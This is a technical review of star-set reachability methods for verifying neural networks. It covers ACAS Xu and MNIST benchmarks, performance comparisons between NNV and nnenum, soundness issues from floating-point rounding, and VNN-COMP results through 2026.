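Tran, Johnson and colleagues already had the reachable set for this region from the earlier test. It consists of 421 stars, far fewer than the theoretical maximum of 2³⁰⁰. Sixty of them reach the unsafe region, and the program built the full set of violating inputs, a union of 60 stars, in 0.99 seconds. That time excludes computing the reachable set, which took an average of 95% of the verification time in the main experiments. Once the reachable set is known, checking another requirement on the same inputs therefore takes little time.

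Stars differ in size and only part of each one may violate the requirement, so 60 stars out of 421 does not mean that 14% of the inputs are unsafe. Tran and colleagues plot the violating inputs but do not estimate how much of the region these inputs fill. They suggest that such inputs could serve as examples for retraining a network, but they did not try it.

They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, no other approach could construct the complete set of violating inputs. They acknowledge that a single violation is easy to find, often by random simulation. An engineer could use the complete set to see, for example, whether the failures are confined to one small corner of the input region or spread throughout it. The demonstration covers one network and one small region, and constructing the set requires the exact algorithm to finish.

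### Digit recognition

For digit recognition, Tran and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks are about 98% accurate. Each has a single output, a number that should match the digit, whereas most digit classifiers have ten outputs, one score for each digit.

The test uses one image, of the digit 1. Suppose that every pixel may change by up to δ, independently of the others. The network is robust for that δ if no such change alters its answer. Each method searched for the largest δ that it could certify, to within 0.0001:

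| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly-style | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timed out |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timed out |

The certified values are lower bounds on robustness, although Tran and colleagues call them "upper bounds". A certificate for δ = 0.0101 guarantees that no change up to that size alters the network's answer. The network may well withstand larger changes that the method is too imprecise to certify. An altered image that the network gets wrong would give an upper bound, but the paper reports no search for such an image. For four of the five networks, readers therefore cannot tell how close any of the methods came to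 the true value.

On the smallest network, the exact method certified 0.0058, so the approximate star's 0.0048 is at most 83% of the true value. Above 0.0058, the exact method produced too many stars and ran out of memory. On the other four networks, it reached the one-hour limit. With 784 inputs, the geometric limit on the number of pieces does little to keep that number small.

On the three networks with several hidden layers, the approximate star certified 4 to 24% more than the zonotope and 4 to 6% more than the DeepPoly-style analysis. All three methods gave the same value on the networks with one hidden layer. Imprecision there has no later hidden layer to grow in, and any difference was apparently too small to show up in the search.

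These gains are smaller than they look. MNIST stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, so one level is about 0.0039 if the normalised values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The certificates for the two single-layer networks are smaller than one level, so they cover no other image that the format can store. When the certificates are rounded down to whole grey levels, the approximate star and the DeepPoly-style analysis certify the same amount on all five networks: one level, two levels, two levels, none and none. Because of this and the choice of a single image, the digit test is much weaker evidence for the triangle than the ACAS Xu results are.

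Tran and colleagues write that they left Reluplex and polytopes out of this test because neither can handle so many inputs. Other exact methods could handle them. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* describes MIPVerify, a tool that finds the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. This gives the true robustness value, whereas the star method could only bound it from below. MIPVerify's developers demonstrated it on digit networks with thousands of neurons and found that its running time depends mainly on how many neurons could have either sign, and much less on network size.

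## Later measurements, and the tools built on star sets

All 17 network-property pairs in the 2019 test were safe, but a user can't assume that a new pair will be. Within a year, Bak, Tran and colleagues ran a broader test, reported in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). They checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, a total of 180 pairs, with a limit of ten minutes per pair on a six-core laptop. Tran and Johnson co-wrote both papers, so the test was not independent, but its results are less favorable to the original software than the 2019 results.

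### All 45 networks

NNV's exact star method finished all 90 pairs for properties 3 and 4, and none of the 90 for properties 1 and 2. Its approximate star method proved 68 of the 135 pairs that are safe, about half, compared with 14 of 17 in 2019. The 2019 selection was evidently easier for the approximate method.

Bak and colleagues' verdicts also include 34 violations of property 2. Reluplex had reported 35, and Wang and colleagues had lowered that to 33, so one of the two violations they dismissed was apparently real. Results from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, support the count of 34. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem, with 139 proofs and 47 violations, the same totals as the 2020 verdicts.

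### Making each path cheaper

Bak and colleagues built their improvements into a separate program, nnenum. It still enumerates every path through the network, where a path is one sequence of signs that leads to one final star. The improvements reduce the computation needed to follow each path.

The first change was to search depth-first, following one star to the output before returning to the others, instead of working layer by layer. This makes little difference to the running time on a safe network, because every path must be checked anyway, but on an unsafe one the program can stop at the first violation it reaches. Within ten minutes, the depth-first search solved about 120 pairs, compared with about 90 for the layer-by-layer search. It also keeps fewer stars in memory, but a run that stops early returns one violation rather than the complete set.

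Most of the remaining time went into LPs, two for each neuron in each star. nnenum avoids one of the two by keeping a sample point with each star. In the example network from earlier, suppose the sample is the input (1, 0). The first hidden neuron then receives 1, so its input can be positive. Only one LP is needed, to find the minimum and check whether the input can also be negative.

A zonotope can make the other LP unnecessary too. Alongside each star, nnenum keeps a zonotope that contains it, and first checks the zonotope's range for each neuron, which takes no LP. If that range lies entirely on one side of zero, so does the star's, and the neuron needs no LP. Otherwise, nnenum uses the sample point and the LP solver. A zonotope cannot include the constraint that a split adds, so the first version ignored these constraints. This is safe because the zonotope still contains the star, but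 after many splits its ranges are much too wide to show which side of zero the star lies on.

Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the zonotope after each split by giving each coefficient its own interval and trimming the intervals to fit the new constraint. For example, if α₁ and α₂ both lie between −1 and 1 and a split adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, then neither coefficient can be negative, and the box of possible values shrinks to a quarter of its size. The trimming can use all the constraints at once, which requires solving more LPs, or only the newest constraint, which requires only simple geometry. The geometric version is less precise but was faster overall.

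They also moved the range calculation to the start of each layer. If a neuron's sign is fixed before a split, it stays fixed in both halves, so the program does not need to check it again.

These are the times in seconds for three of the pairs, with each row adding to the one above:

| Version | Property 1, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 2, network 4-5 (unsafe) | Property 3, network 1-1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
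| Layer by layer | over 600 | over 600 | 561 |
| Depth-first | over 600 | 470 | 526 |
| Minimum and maximum by LP | 399 | 239 | 232 |
| Sample point | 166 | 97 | 116 |
| Zonotope check | 159 | 94 | 80 |
| Ranges at start of layer | 129 | 71 | 58 |
| Zonotope trimmed after splits | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 12 threads | 10 | 2 | 12 |

(The first two versions test a neuron's sign by cutting the star in both directions and checking whether each half is empty.)

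The sample point, which needs almost no extra computation, more than halved the time in the first two columns. The zonotope check saved little more time there until the program began trimming. With all the improvements and a single thread, nnenum solved 166 of the 180 pairs, and the other 14 all involved property 1. With 12 threads it solved all 180, the slowest in 408 seconds. Property 1 on network 1-1 took 10 seconds on the laptop, compared with 1,481 seconds on 90 cores for the 2019 software.

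Property 9 gives the clearest comparison between NNV and nnenum. The reported number of paths explored was 338,600 for both, so nnenum's speedup cannot come from skipping paths. NNV took 12,576 seconds, or about 37 milliseconds per path, while nnenum took 88 seconds, or about a quarter of a millisecond per path. Other differences between the two programs also contribute to this gap, along with the algorithmic changes.

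nnenum also divides the work between cores differently. Each thread keeps its own stock of stars and passes some on when another thread runs out, so no thread has to wait for a layer to finish. Bak and colleagues tested this with property 2 on network 4-2, which had defeated every tool in an earlier evaluation. One laptop thread took 655 seconds to follow its 484,555 paths, and a 48-core server took about 15. Up to the number of physical cores, doubling the cores roughly halved the time.

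### Stars against other exact methods

In the 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues reported that ReluVal was between 4 and 150 times faster than NNV's exact star method on property 3 for networks 1-1 to 1-6. ReluVal was therefore a better choice than the original star software for a user who only wanted to know whether a property held.

nnenum changed this picture, though not everywhere. Bak and colleagues compared it with Neurify, which computes loose bounds first and splits only where these fail to settle the question. Neurify solved 173 of the 180 pairs and ran out of time on seven, all for property 2. On property 1 it was far ahead, at 0.1 seconds for network 1-1 against 10 for nnenum. That network's score for "clear of conflict" never reaches 1, far below the limit of 1500, so even a very loose bound is enough.

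With property 1 set aside, nnenum was generally faster on anything that took longer than about two seconds. Property 3 on network 1-1 took it 12 seconds and Neurify 104. The other properties were mixed:

| Property | nnenum | Neurify | NNV exact | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 s | 12 s | 671 s | 1,969 s |
| 7 | 5,948 s | 804 s | no result | no result |
| 8 | 0.7 s | 64 s | no result | no result |
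| 9 | 88 s | 393 s | 12,576 s | 15,235 s |
| 10 | 12 s | 1 s | 457 s | 2,795 s |

Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

A fast exact method also makes the approximate star less useful. nnenum quickly settled all 68 network-property pairs that the approximate star could prove. The largest difference in time was on property 3 for network 3-3, where the exact method took 3.1 seconds and the approximate one took 1.2. Running the approximate method first would have saved a lot of time in 2019, but it saves almost none here.

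Bak and colleagues did not expect this success to carry over to large image networks. Their program, nnenum, worked on networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the permitted changes to the image were small enough. But the number of paths soon becomes too large, so they concluded that path enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks and recommended approximating first and refining where necessary. They also acknowledged that they might have tuned nnenum to a single set of benchmarks.

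### Rounding errors

The proofs of soundness assume exact arithmetic, but NNV and nnenum both use LP solvers that work with rounded numbers. If rounding makes a neuron's minimum input come out slightly above zero when it is slightly below, the program skips a split and loses part of the reachable set. In principle, an unsafe network could then pass verification. Bak and colleagues did not fix this because they knew of no fast LP solver that rounded its results in the safe direction. Reluplex and Marabou have the same weakness. Agreement between tools makes a serious error less likely but doesn't rule one out.

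Rounding has since affected competition results. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of a millionth. NNV came fifth of seven tools and nnenum sixth in the ranking with no tolerance, and they swapped places in the other.

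The organisers tightened the rules in 2026 to require that a counterexample's input lie exactly within the permitted region. That year Ladner and colleagues counted 58 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for nnenum, 54 of them on a set of sentence classifiers. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, so nnenum scored 2.9 out of 100 on that set although it solved 78% of the problems. The stricter rule may be the reason for the errors, since an LP solver can easily return a point slightly outside the region because of rounding.

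### From lists of numbers to images, graphs and weights

While nnenum made star-set analysis faster, the Vanderbilt group applied it to more kinds of network. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) first extended it to convolutional networks, which process images. An ImageStar is a star whose centre and basis vectors are images. A convolution is an affine map, so applying it to an ImageStar takes as little computation as applying an ordinary layer's weights to a star. nnenum also uses ImageStars.

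NNV 2.0 (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) added support for recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and networks defined by differential equations. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version and treats its various sets as instances of one template. The centre and basis vectors are whole clips for video, and hold the values at the nodes and edges for power grids and other graphs.

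The ModelStar variant lets the network's weights vary as well as its inputs. This is useful because engineers often round weights to save memory, which changes them slightly. Tumlin and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing the weights of one layer by up to 0.2% of their range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. Using ModelStar, they proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, compared with 13 using an earlier method. The video variant, which is at an earlier stage, certified seven of ten four-frame clips.

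NNV3's tests on ACAS Xu covered 20 networks for each of properties 3 and 4. The approximate star proved 19 of the 34 safe network-property pairs in less than a second on average. The exact star proved 17 and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the other 17. In 2020, however, NNV's exact method had finished every pair for these two properties within ten minutes, so the two tests must have differed in some setting, perhaps the number of parallel processes.

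For larger networks, NNV3 offers a weaker guarantee. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs, fits a simpler model to the results and enlarges that model's output set to allow for the errors it observed. Tumlin and colleagues applied this to TinyYOLO, an object detector, and settled three properties in about two minutes each. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new input drawn from the same distribution as the samples has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set. Unlike the 2019 algorithms, this method is not sound, because the set can leave out some outputs and the method may therefore miss a rare violation. The stated probability also does not apply to inputs found by an attacker, since these are not drawn at random.

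Tumlin and colleagues say that NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the core mechanism of language models, but NNV's documentation already lists vision transformers among the supported types.

Since its first release, NNV has also been able to analyse a network together with the physical system it controls. ACAS Xu shows why this is needed. Each of its ten properties concerns a single advisory from a single network. In flight, advisories change the aircraft's course, and the last advisory determines which network gives the next one. Proving all ten properties would therefore not prove that two aircraft stay apart.

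### How star-based tools compare today

In VNN-COMP the organisers run every tool on machines of similar cost. Bak and Johnson are among the organisers and also enter tools of their own, but the evaluation is automatic and the results are public. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, four of which use star sets. The table shows these four and the winner, on the main track of 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Place | Problems solved | ACAS Xu, of 186 |
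|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 186 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | 177 |
| n2v | 8 | 1,677 | 118 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 183 |

α,β-CROWN had already won every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. Like the original DeepPoly, it carries linear bounds through the network without solving LPs. It adjusts these bounds to make the final result as tight as possible, and splits the problem into cases only where the result is still undecided. Graphics processors can handle many such cases at once. The star tools rely on LP solvers that run on ordinary processors, and an exact star analysis splits at every undecided neuron whether or not the property depends on it.

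ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools. nnenum proved all 139 safe cases within the limit of about two minutes each and missed only three violations. It ranked low overall largely because it entered 13 sets of problems, while the winner entered 24. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* gives a more favourable view of it. In the 2022 competition, nnenum was competitive on fully connected networks, where it and a rival tool, PeregriNN, each solved many problems that the other could not.

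NNV's results varied widely between problem sets. It solved all 62 problems about predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts. On 80 problems about the stability of a drone controller with six inputs, it found nine violations and produced no proofs, while α,β-CROWN solved all 80. NNV's entry includes the sampling method, so some of its proofs may be only probabilistic.

nnenum's proofs do not have that qualification, and they show how far stars now reach. It proved 50 of 100 properties of image classifiers with between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The permitted changes were minute, however, such as moving the camera by a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters.

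Vibecheck, which came second, is also from Bak's group. Doug Wehbe and Bak made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It uses star sets alongside zonotopes, adjustable linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN, and a case-splitting search that runs on a graphics processor.
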